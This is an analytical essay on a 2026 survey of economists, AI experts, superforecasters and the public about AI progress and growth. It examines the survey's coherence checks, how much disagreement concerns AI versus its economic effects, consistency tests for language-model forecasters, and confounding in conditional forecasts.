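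Only the range check catches a clear logical error, and it works for medians as well as means. Suppose the highest of someone's three conditional medians is 3.3%. In every scenario, they give at least a 50% chance to growth of 3.3% or less, so they must also do so overall, whatever weights they put on the scenarios. Their unconditional median therefore can't be higher than 3.3%. By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than their lowest conditional median. An answer outside this range is consistent only if the respondent thinks the scenarios don't cover everything, for instance because they expect AI far beyond the "rapid" description. The survey asked which scenario would match the world best, so such a future should count as rapid, but a respondent who took the description literally might not have treated it that way.

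The weighted-average check should be more demanding, but the limit printed in the survey's appendix is very loose. A forecaster fails only if the weighted average of their scenario answers differs from their unconditional forecast by more than five times that forecast. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth would fail only if their scenario answers averaged more than 15% or less than −10%. Someone who forecasts 61% labor force participation couldn't fail, since their scenario answers would have to average more than 366%. The "five times" may be a misprint. If it isn't, the check could catch a misplaced decimal point in a growth forecast but few ordinary inconsistencies.

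The other checks flag unusual answers, but some of those are real opinions. The limits for labor force participation were 25% and 85%. Among the ten superforecasters who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress, the median forecast of participation in 2050 was 30%, close to the lower limit.

### How many people failed?

Karger and colleagues emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, explained the check, and invited them to look again. They said nobody had to change an answer that reflected a real belief. People who spent substantial time reviewing or updating their answers could receive another $50. The researchers did not contact participants from the public.

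After the revisions, only the range check led to exclusion. If a person still failed it for an outcome in a given year, all their forecasts of that outcome for that year were excluded. The main charts include only people with forecasts for both years.

| | Surveyed | Left in growth chart | Left in participation chart | Growth by 2030 if rapid, before → after | Growth by 2050 if rapid, before → after |
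|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 | 4.0% → 3.7% | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 | 3.9% → 3.7% | 4.5% → 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 226 | 3.8% → 3.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% |

The medians changed little. Growth forecasts generally became slightly more cautious, though the economists' unconditional forecasts stayed at 2.5% for both years. Participation forecasts changed in both directions. Under rapid progress, the AI experts' forecast for 2050 fell from 55% to 54%, while the superforecasters' rose from 53.5% to 54.6%.

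The public's failure rate is high for such a lenient test. Someone who wrote down four different numbers in random order would fail half the time, when the unconditional one was the highest or lowest. Among the public, 26% failed for growth in 2030 and 36% for participation in 2050, so many of those who passed may have done so by luck. The experts' lower rates aren't directly comparable, because the experts had a chance to correct their answers first.

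A stricter test also found problems among the remaining respondents. For five outcomes, including growth and participation, respondents had given 10th and 90th percentiles as well as medians, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects median growth of 6% if it happens. That implies at least a 10% chance of growth above 6%, so their unconditional 90th percentile must be at least 6%. If they gave an unconditional median of 2.5% and a 90th percentile of 3.5%, they would pass the range check as long as their forecast for slow progress was below 2.5%, but their answers would still contradict each other.

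Karger and colleagues looked for this kind of error by fitting a smooth distribution to each set of answers. If $p$ is the chance of rapid progress, $\mu$ stands for means and $\sigma^2$ for variances, then the unconditional variance must satisfy

$$\sigma_U^2 = p\,\sigma_R^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_M^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_R - \mu_M)^2$$

where $R$ is the rapid scenario and $M$ the other two combined. The survey provides everything except $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M^2$. The weighted-average rule gives $\mu_M$, and the equation then gives $\sigma_M^2$. If this comes out negative, the person's unconditional forecast is too narrow to contain their own view of rapid progress.

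The paper's text says that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions failed, depending on the outcome and year, but its table shows 6% to 16%. In the table, the range is 22% to 42% for the public and 0% to 17% for superforecasters. Some failures may come from fitting a normal curve to growth forecasts with a long upper tail. Still, respondents seem to have had more trouble with the width of their forecasts than with the middle.

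### Does asking people to revise reveal what they believe?

A reminder that catches a typing error, such as 25% instead of 2.5%, brings the data closer to the person's opinion. The effect is less clear when the reminder catches confused thinking. A person whose unconditional forecast is 1.8%, and whose scenario forecasts are 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, can pass the range check by changing the 1.8% to 2.0%, the smallest edit that works. If they gave the scenarios the average economist's probabilities, their unconditional forecast should have been about 2.5%. The new number may be no closer to anything they believe.

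The reminders about unusual answers worry me because some people learned from them that they disagreed with the majority.

Such a reminder can make a dissenter conform without learning anything about AI, which would reduce the measured disagreement among experts. Inviting experts to keep their real beliefs makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

Nobody asked the public to revise their answers, so they provide a partial comparison. Exclusion alone lowered their median growth forecasts under rapid progress by 0.3 points for 2030 and 0.5 for 2050, which shows that it can produce changes as large as those in the expert groups. Karger and colleagues do not separate the effects of revision and exclusion for the experts. They could do so by publishing how many people revised, and whether those people changed their conditional or their unconditional answers. Asking the same people again some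 months later, without showing them their earlier answers, would better test whether the revised answers were real beliefs. If they were, people should mostly give them again.

### Every task, but not every job

The largest apparent contradiction in this field is in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which has a 69-year gap between the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so there should be no gap.

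Sarma and colleagues read the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This reading would remove the contradiction, but the survey instructions excluded adoption from both answers, so deployment can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instructions.

The gap was wider a year earlier, when the dates were 2060 and 2164. Both dates moved earlier in the 2023 survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. If respondents had one stable view of capability and added a fixed delay for adoption, the two dates should have moved by similar amounts. The word "occupation" seems instead to prompt a different and vaguer picture of the future. Sarma and colleagues note that a question's framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, but that is far less than the 69-year gap. Since these are aggregate dates, they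 can't show how many respondents contradicted themselves.

### How people judge conditional probabilities

A detailed story can seem more likely than a simpler one, even when the simpler one must be true for the detailed one to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested this on professional analysts and planners at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Detailed AI scenarios might also seem more likely than they are, though asking for the best match, as the 2026 survey did, should help.

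When conditional and unconditional answers conflict, it isn't obvious which to correct. In *On the Provenance of Judgments of Conditional Probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) briefly showed people scenes made up of shapes and asked about the chances of various combinations. People's direct estimates of conditional probabilities did not match the ones implied by their other answers, and the direct estimates were closer to the truth. This is mildly encouraging for surveys that ask conditional questions directly, but it may not apply to AI forecasts, because participants had seen the shapes they were judging and nobody has seen an economy with rapid AI progress.

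Researchers can also use incoherence to decide how much weight to give each person's forecasts. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) ask each person extra, logically related questions, adjust the answers until they are coherent, and give more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. In their two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. Excluding people who fail a coherence check is a crude version of the same idea, with weights of one and zero.

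An economist who answers 2.5% to all four growth questions passes every check in the 2026 survey, whether they have concluded that AI won't matter or have stopped paying attention. Coherence weighting would favor this person over someone who thought hard about each scenario and made a small error. Researchers can't find out whether coherence weighting improves forecasts for 2030 until the outcomes are known.

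### Testing AI forecasters

Language models are convenient to test this way because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores a model by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers, much as the bookmaker did with Nadia. The trader bets against a market maker whose prices are the model's probabilities and whose payouts follow a logarithmic rule.

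The simplest check asks for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. If the model answers $a$ to the first question and $1-b$ to the second, then $a$ and $b$ should be equal. The guaranteed profit works out as

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right)$$

which is zero when they are. A model fails if the profit is at least 0.01. That is about what it would score for giving each of two rival parties a 55% chance of winning the same election, for a total of 110%. The logarithmic rule punishes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Answers of 10% and 100% also add up to 110%, but their score is about ten times as high. This matters for forecasts of catastrophe, where most of the probabilities are small.

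*Consistency Checks* and later work have found plenty of failures.

 

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews this research and reports substantial violations even in models that reason at length before answering. It also reports that more consistent models tend to forecast more accurately.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026) tests 15 models on stock-market forecasts, using 365,100 answers. The models differed more in coherence than in accuracy, and the more coherent ones were again more accurate on average. Coherence also depended strongly on how the researchers asked for the forecasts, and the same may be true of people.

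In October, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) set out a two-part test using questions about future political, economic and technological events. The researchers first ask a model for related probabilities separately, then ask for the same ones in a single chat. The second part is easier because the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit. A survey respondent who gets an email about an inconsistency is in a similar position.

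Developers can also train models to be more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* describes several successful attempts and proposes a penalty for incoherence during training. This raises the same doubt as asking economists to revise, since a model could learn to make its probabilities consistent without learning anything about the world. For example, a model that gives every event a 50% chance passes the simplest check, which is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

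## Does conditioning separate disagreement about timelines from disagreement about takeoff?

Economists' forecasts of AI progress and growth are roughly consistent with each other, so researchers can use them to work out whether people disagree more about AI progress or about its effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded that economists and AI insiders differ mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with their survey and concluded that the disagreement is mainly about AI's effects on growth. Their result seems right for the economists they surveyed. But it follows almost entirely from how little extra growth those economists expect from rapid AI progress, so it is weak evidence about people who expect much more growth.

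### Fourteen published forecasts

Cunningham lists 14 estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth in output or productivity. Twelve of them are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 and 30.

The two high estimates assume much more capable AI than the lowest one. Daron Acemoglu, who made the lowest estimate, assumed that AI could affect 20% of US work tasks and that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The 18-point estimate, by Anton Korinek and a co-author, assumes that machines can do every task within 20 years, and the 30-point estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a model in which they can do most tasks in that time.

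Korinek also co-wrote the 2.8-point estimate, which assumed only that generative AI makes office and other cognitive workers 30% more productive. So the same economist arrived at 2.8 or 18 depending on the AI he assumed. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," and Korinek's two estimates are good evidence for it.

But some of the 14 estimates are conditional forecasts rather than predictions. Korinek's 18 points would follow from full automation in 20 years, and Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model, doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next decade. Acemoglu's estimate is closer to an unconditional forecast. When a modeller assumes powerful AI to see what would happen, that assumption will naturally explain much of the difference from other estimates.

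Forecasts also differ on how much growth the same share of automated tasks would produce. By Acemoglu's figures, automating 4.6% of tasks raises productivity by 0.71% over ten years. If the effect grew in proportion, automating 40% of tasks would raise productivity by about 6%, or 0.6 points a year. Epoch AI's model predicts that the world economy would be growing by 12% a year at that level of automation, against a recent average of about 3%. Adding Acemoglu's 0.6 points to the recent average still leaves a gap of about eight points between the two forecasts. The comparison is rough, because Acemoglu's method suits small changes and Epoch AI's model includes enormous investment in computing.

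AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) also finds both kinds of disagreement. It traces part of the spread in forecasts to disagreement about AI, specifically whether it will master work that has no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. It traces another part to disagreement about the economy, specifically how much regulation, licensing and liability will slow adoption. On this account, Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth and the OECD barely 0.5 because they disagree about adoption, though both accept that AI does useful work. The last part is disagreement about whether AI can automate research, which depends on both AI and the economy.

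People can also disagree about AI's economic effects when they explicitly assume the same AI capabilities. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and expects the other to disagree. "Explosive" here means at least ten times the average growth rate of the past century, for at least a decade.

### Dividing the variance into four parts

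Few forecasters have published both how likely they think a given level of AI is and what they expect if it arrives, so published forecasts can't settle the question. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for both and measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the overall spread of possible outcomes.

As in their coherence test, they merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and worked out each person's forecast for it from the other answers. They left out people who failed that test.

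Now imagine a lottery. Pick an economist at random, pick a scenario using that economist's own probabilities, and draw a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario. The results vary from draw to draw, and the variance has four sources. Let $Y$ be growth, $I$ the economist picked and $R$ the scenario. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}(Y) ={}& E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R, I)\big] && \text{own uncertainty about growth}\\
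&+ E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)\big] && \text{disagreement about growth}\\
&+ E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R] \mid I)\big] && \text{own uncertainty about the scenario}\\
&+ \mathrm{Var}\big(E[E[Y \mid R] \mid I]\big) && \text{disagreement about the scenario}
\end{aligned}
$$

The two lines on growth cover what happens within a scenario, and the two lines on the scenario cover which scenario occurs. "Own uncertainty" is what a single forecaster doesn't know, and "disagreement" is how much forecasters differ from one another. If Cunningham is right, forecasters should disagree much more about which scenario will occur than about growth within it.

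Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters, A and B. Each one's growth forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A's probability is four times B's, so four-fifths of the lottery's rapid draws come from A, and average growth in those draws is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. By the same method, average growth in the other draws is 2.24%, so the gap between the scenarios is 5.36 points. The four parts are as follows.

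| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.19 | 3% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 5.36² × average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9 | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 5.36² × 0.15² | 0.65 | 11% |

The 0.15 in the last row is how far each forecaster's probability is from the 25% average. A and B disagree by two points about growth under rapid progress, but their disagreement about the probability of rapid progress matters more than three times as much. So the method can produce Cunningham's result from forecasts like these.

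### What the survey answers gave

The economists' answers gave a very different pattern. The table shows the shares for GDP growth.

| Share of variance in GDP growth | Own uncertainty about growth | Disagreement about growth | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
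| AI experts, 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 78.3% | 18.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty about growth. Of the part that comes from disagreement among economists about 2030, 98% is about growth within a scenario and 2% is about how likely each scenario is. Karger and colleagues repeated the calculation for labor force participation, unemployment, household income and the concentration of wealth, and did the same with the public's forecasts. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are never exceeded 0.8% of the total variance for any group, outcome or date.

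They conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, but the figures don't show that the disagreement is mainly about highly capable AI. Of the 16.1% for economists in 2030, only 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario, and the other 10.5 come from the merged slow and moderate one. Some of those 10.5 points must reflect ordinary disagreement about growth, since the economists' written explanations also mention aging, trade wars and falling immigration. Economists differ more about growth under rapid progress, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points compared with 0.5 otherwise, but that disagreement gets less weight because they give rapid progress only a 14% chance on average.

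Merging the two scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, but one thinks slow progress is much more likely than the other does. They will expect different growth in the merged scenario, and the method counts this as disagreement about growth. If the chance of slow progress within the merged scenario varies across economists with a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points, this effect accounts for about 1% of the total variance. That is several times the reported 0.3%, but far below 16.1%.

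### Why disagreement about the scenario had to be small

In the formula, disagreement about the scenario is simply

$$\Delta^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between average growth with rapid progress and without it, and $p$ is each person's probability of rapid progress. To see why, give everyone the group's average growth forecasts and let only their probabilities differ. A person's expected growth is then the average without rapid progress plus $p\Delta$, and the variance of that across people is $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$.

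The published shares are enough to recover both quantities. The two scenario parts together equal $\Delta^2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of rapid progress. For economists in 2030 they make up 5.1% of a total variance of 2.23, or 0.114. With $\bar p$ at 14%, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 0.12, so

$$\Delta \approx \sqrt{0.114 / 0.12} \approx 0.97$$

The gap in growth is about one percentage point, so the 0.3% share implies that economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that gap, an 8-point difference in probability changes expected growth by less than a tenth of a point.

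With a gap this small, no amount of disagreement about AI could have changed the ranking. If 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain that it wouldn't happen, all 5.1% would have been disagreement about the scenario, which is still less than a third of 16.1%. The survey's conclusion therefore nearly restates another finding, that economists expect rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth by 2030.

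For these economists, the conclusion is still true and useful. Convincing them all that rapid progress was coming would raise their growth forecasts by less than a point. But the result would change for people who expect a larger gap, $\Delta$. If only $\Delta$ widened and the economists' other 2030 figures stayed the same, disagreement about the scenario would grow with the square of the gap. It would reach the 16.1% part when the gap was $\sqrt{16.1/0.3} \approx 7.3$ times as wide, or about 7 points. Because the published 0.3% is rounded, the answer could be anywhere between 6.6 and 7.8 points. For AI experts, the same calculation gives a gap of about 5 points.

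The economists forecast growth of about 2.3% without rapid AI progress, so a 7-point gap means growth of a little over 9% with rapid progress. People who expect 10% or more are therefore just past the crossing point, at which disagreement about AI progress and disagreement about its effects contribute equally to the variance. In a group of such people who otherwise differed as much as the economists do, disagreement about progress would matter slightly more. Both contributions would be small (about 4% of the variance each at the crossing point), because about 70% of the variance would come from each person's own uncertainty about whether rapid progress would happen.

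The survey would have had trouble detecting such a group. Karger and colleagues capped the pooled distributions at 10% growth to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. With growth of 2.3% otherwise, the capped figures allow a gap of at most 7.7 points, barely above the crossing point. For 2050, the economists' crossing point is about 12 points by the same arithmetic, which is more than the cap allows. At least a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in 2050 under rapid progress, so the cap removes part of the disagreement in question.

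Timing also keeps the gap narrow for 2030. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts labelled 2030 cover the years 2025 to 2029. A person can believe that rapid progress will transform the economy and still expect little of that effect before the milestone is reached. One survey participant, writing in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), expects US growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, but thinks AI's effects on the economy will start to become obvious around early 2030.

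### Adding the insiders

Adding real insiders to a panel of economists would change several things at once, though holding everything else fixed makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose half of a panel has the typical economist's views and the other half are hypothetical insiders who give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 10% growth if it happens.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Unconditional forecast |
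|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Insiders | 50% | 10% | 2.3% | 6.2% |

On this panel, disagreement about growth contributes about twice as much variance as disagreement about which scenario will occur. The insiders' forecasts widen the gap between scenarios, as Cunningham's view requires, but the insiders also disagree sharply with the economists about growth under rapid progress.

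The unconditional forecasts differ by 3.7 percentage points, and it is hard to say how much of that is about AI. If the economists adopted the insiders' 50% probability of reaching the milestone, their forecast would rise to only 2.8%. If they adopted the insiders' forecast of 10% growth after the milestone, it would rise to 3.4%. They would have to adopt both to reach 6.2%. But adopting either of the economists' estimates would bring the insiders' forecast most of the way down to the economists'. Neither disagreement is the main one, because each increases the other's effect on the forecast.

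The four parts also measure something slightly different from disagreement between headline forecasts. Ruth and Tom, the invented forecasters from the start, both have a headline forecast of 3% growth, but Ruth thinks advanced AI is likely and unimportant, while Tom thinks it is unlikely and enormously important. By the four-part method, their disagreement on growth is about seven times as large as their disagreement on the scenario. The method is good at exposing this kind of hidden disagreement, but Cunningham asks why headline forecasts differ.

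A more direct test would be to assign every economist the same probability of rapid progress and measure how much closer their unconditional forecasts become. Karger and colleagues have the data to do this. The result would probably support their conclusion for 2030, because differences in probability change a typical economist's forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the middle half of the unconditional forecasts ranges from 2% to 3%.

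### Who took part, and what they pictured

The survey found little of the disagreement between AI experts and economists that it was meant to explain. AI experts gave rapid progress an average probability of 16%, close to the economists' 14%, and both groups' median unconditional growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the two groups, disagreement about growth accounted for 15.5% of the variance and disagreement about the scenario for 0.4%, almost the same shares as among economists alone.

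Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, was surprised by how cautious the AI experts were, and suspects that the people who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time off work to answer. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 people at AI companies, before removing duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. It took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, which may not attract someone who thinks the next few years at an AI company will change the world. Nobody knows how the others would have answered, but with a response rate near 1%, this kind of bias could be large. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the industry.

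They also warn that two people who both assume rapid progress may picture different mixtures of software and robotics. Their growth forecasts will then differ because they imagine different AI, but the method will count the difference as a disagreement about economics. Each scenario also covers a wide range, so someone who thinks progress will only just qualify as rapid is grouped with someone who expects it to go far beyond the description.

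Karger and colleagues think these problems had little effect. In the written explanations, people who departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Bayesian Investor, a participant, agrees that differences in what people pictured probably explain little of the disagreement about early 2030, but thinks those differences grew large for later years.

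The survey form may have narrowed the gap between scenarios. It displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to that data. If so, the economists' answers understate how much they would, on reflection, expect from rapid progress, and therefore how much their disagreement about AI matters.

### Splitting the respondents

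In a simpler test of the conclusion, Karger and colleagues split economists at the median probability they gave to rapid AI progress and compared the two halves' forecasts. The half that thought rapid progress more likely expected slightly faster economic growth and slightly lower labor force participation, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily.

This follows from the one-point gap, so it isn't separate support for their conclusion. An economist at the upper quartile gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and one at the lower quartile about 7%. With a one-point gap, that difference in probability accounts for 0.13 points of growth by 2030.

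Splitting people by how much growth they expected by 2030 if progress was rapid made a much bigger difference. The dividing line was 5%, and 23% of economists (after weighting), 36% of AI experts and 29% of superforecasters were at or above it.

| Economists' median forecast of labor force participation, 2050 | Expect growth of 5% or more if rapid | Expect less than 5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
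| If progress is rapid | 46.6% | 58.0% | 11.4 points |
| Unconditional | 53.3% | 60.0% | 6.7 points |

People who think AI would greatly speed up growth also think it would push many people out of work, so the disagreement about effects extends beyond growth. The 6.7-point difference between the two groups' unconditional forecasts is harder to explain. If both groups gave rapid progress a 14% chance, their 11.4-point difference under that scenario would account for only about 1.6 points of it. Even a 30% chance would account for only 3.4. These estimates are approximate because the figures are medians and the high-growth group has only 15 economists, but much of the difference seems to concern scenarios in which AI progress is *not* rapid by 2030.

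A second survey allows a comparison between groups with different views on AI progress. In February 2026 the LEAP panel, whose members were more confident about AI than the first survey's respondents, answered a shortened version of the same questions.

| Median economist | Main survey (October 2025 to February 2026) | LEAP (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
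| Growth by 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth by 2030 if rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth by 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth by 2050 if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation in 2050 if rapid | 55% | 55% |

AI experts and superforecasters in LEAP also thought rapid progress was more likely than their counterparts in the main survey did. The median probability was 23% among LEAP's AI experts, compared with 15% in the main survey, and 15% among its superforecasters, compared with 10%. Karger and colleagues take this as early evidence that people's timelines are getting shorter, though the samples differ. LEAP's earlier scenario question asked what share of a panel would choose each scenario, and if the February version kept that wording, the wording could explain part of the change.

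The economists' growth forecasts for 2030 hardly differ between the surveys, which is again what we should expect from the scenario probabilities. Raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth, and moving 15 points of probability from slow to moderate progress adds about another 0.1. For 2050, LEAP's economists expected about half a percentage point more growth than those in the other survey in each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Their higher unconditional forecast therefore can't come mainly from giving rapid progress a higher probability. Perhaps they were also more optimistic about AI progress after 2030.

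### What happens after 2030

The scenarios don't specify AI progress after 2030, so people's growth forecasts for 2050 also depend on how they expect AI to develop between those years. The survey records disagreement about that development as disagreement about growth. Conditioning on capability by 2030 therefore separates AI progress up to 2030 from later progress, but it doesn't separate timelines from capability takeoff.

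In the February survey, the Bayesian Investor participant gave slow progress a 3% chance, moderate progress 48% and rapid progress 49%. This person expected AI and robots to replace most human labor in the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress, with the two dates only a couple of years apart, so the scenarios would look much the same by 2050. Within each scenario, this person disagrees hugely about growth with an economist who expects 2.5%, but much of that disagreement comes from different expectations about AI in the 2030s.

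Some AI experts seem to have reasoned in a similar way. Assuming slow AI progress until 2030, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 1.9% to 2.6% for the five years to 2030, and from 1.9% to 4.3% for 2050. So a quarter of them expect growth of at least 4.3% for 2050 even if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. They could have another source of growth in mind, but it seems more likely that they expect AI to catch up later. Economists' forecasts for the same case run only from 1.6% to 2.5%.

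The pattern is stronger for labor force participation. Disagreement within the merged slow and moderate scenario accounts for 8.6% of the variance in AI experts' forecasts for 2030 and 51.6% for 2050. For economists, the share rises from 5.4% to 32.2%. Uncertainty about aging and retirement also grows over those 20 years, so not all of the increase comes from disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues didn't ask what AI would be able to do in 2040, so we can't tell how much comes from AI and how much from aging and retirement.

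Disagreements about AI and about economics are hard to separate because better AI could speed up its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests that it could automate regulatory compliance, and the Bayesian Investor participant expects new companies, staffed mostly by AI, to replace those that adopt it slowly. Someone who expects this will forecast fast adoption because of their beliefs about AI's abilities. Conditional questions are still worth asking, but the condition has to describe the AI available during the years being forecast.

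A better set of questions would use two milestones. The earlier could be AI that does all the research work of an AI company as well and as cheaply as its staff. The later could be AI that is better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Respondents would consider five scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

| Earlier milestone reached | Later milestone follows | What the respondent forecasts |
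|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | Within three years | Growth in 2045–2049 |
| Before 2035 | Later or never | Growth in 2045–2049 |
| 2035 to 2049 | Within three years | Growth in 2045–2049 |
| 2035 to 2049 | Later or never | Growth in 2045–2049 |
| Not before 2050 | Not applicable | Growth in 2045–2049 |

Each respondent would give probabilities for the three periods, and then the chance of a short gap for an early arrival and for a later one. With the five growth forecasts and an unconditional one, that makes eleven answers per person. If $d$ is the period in which the earlier milestone arrives and $g$ says whether the gap is short, the answers should satisfy

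$$E[G] = \sum_d P(d) \sum_g P(g \mid d)\; E[G \mid d, g]$$

Here $P(d)$ measures timelines, $P(g \mid d)$ measures capability takeoff and $E[G \mid d, g]$ measures the economic response. Researchers could replace each forecaster's estimate of one of these terms at a time with the group's average and see how much the unconditional forecasts converge. They could also check whether people who expect an early arrival also expect a shorter gap, which the AI Futures forecasters were unsure about.

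Suppose an economist and the Bayesian Investor participant both answered. If the economist expected 3% growth even with both milestones reached before 2035, they would disagree about the economy. If the economist expected 20% growth in that case but gave the milestones a 2% chance of arriving by then, they would disagree about AI, and the two sets of probabilities would show whether they differed about the arrival date or about what followed. Robots would need a separate milestone, because someone who pictures superhuman software without capable robots might reasonably forecast much less growth.

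## Do these forecasts show cause, and can they be tested?

An economist who expects 20% growth if AI passes two milestones early may not believe that AI would cause all of it. Early progress would also be evidence about the rest of the world. If AI has advanced that far by 2030, investors have probably kept paying for data centers, no government has stopped the work, and no war has cut off the supply of chips. Those conditions affect growth and jobs too. The gap between forecasts for slow and rapid progress therefore mixes the effect of AI with the effects of whatever made rapid progress possible, a problem statisticians call confounding.

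### One effect, two different gaps

Suppose a forecaster, Irene, thinks growth over the next few years depends on AI and on whether world trade stays open. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if trade stays open | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Growth if trade closes | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Chance that trade stays open | 30% | 80% |
| Conditional forecast of growth | 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.3% | 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.3% |

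Irene believes that rapid AI progress adds half a percentage point to growth whether or not trade is open. Yet her two conditional forecasts differ by a full point, about as much as the economists' did in the 2026 survey. The other half point comes from her treating rapid progress as evidence that trade is open, which she also expects to raise growth.

To isolate AI's effect, she has to keep the chance of open trade the same in both cases. Statisticians write $do(\text{rapid})$ for a world in which something brings about rapid progress without changing the background conditions. If $w$ is the state of trade,

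$$E[G \mid do(\text{rapid})] = \sum_w P(w)\; E[G \mid \text{rapid}, w]$$

An ordinary conditional forecast uses $P(w \mid \text{rapid})$ in place of $P(w)$. If Irene gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, her overall chance of open trade is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. Using 40% in both cases, growth is 2.9% with rapid progress and 2.4% with slow progress, a difference equal to the half a percentage point she believes rapid progress adds.

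Confounding can also hide an effect. Suppose Irene thinks an arms race is the most likely route to rapid progress, so she gives trade a 20% chance of staying open if progress is rapid and a 70% chance if it is slow. Both of her conditional forecasts are then 2.7%, although she still believes that AI adds half a percentage point.

Which forecast is useful depends on who is using it. A pension fund that sees rapid AI progress under way wants the ordinary conditional forecast, because it will be affected by everything that accompanies that progress, whether or not AI caused it. A government deciding whether to slow AI down wants the causal forecast, which estimates the effect of AI itself.

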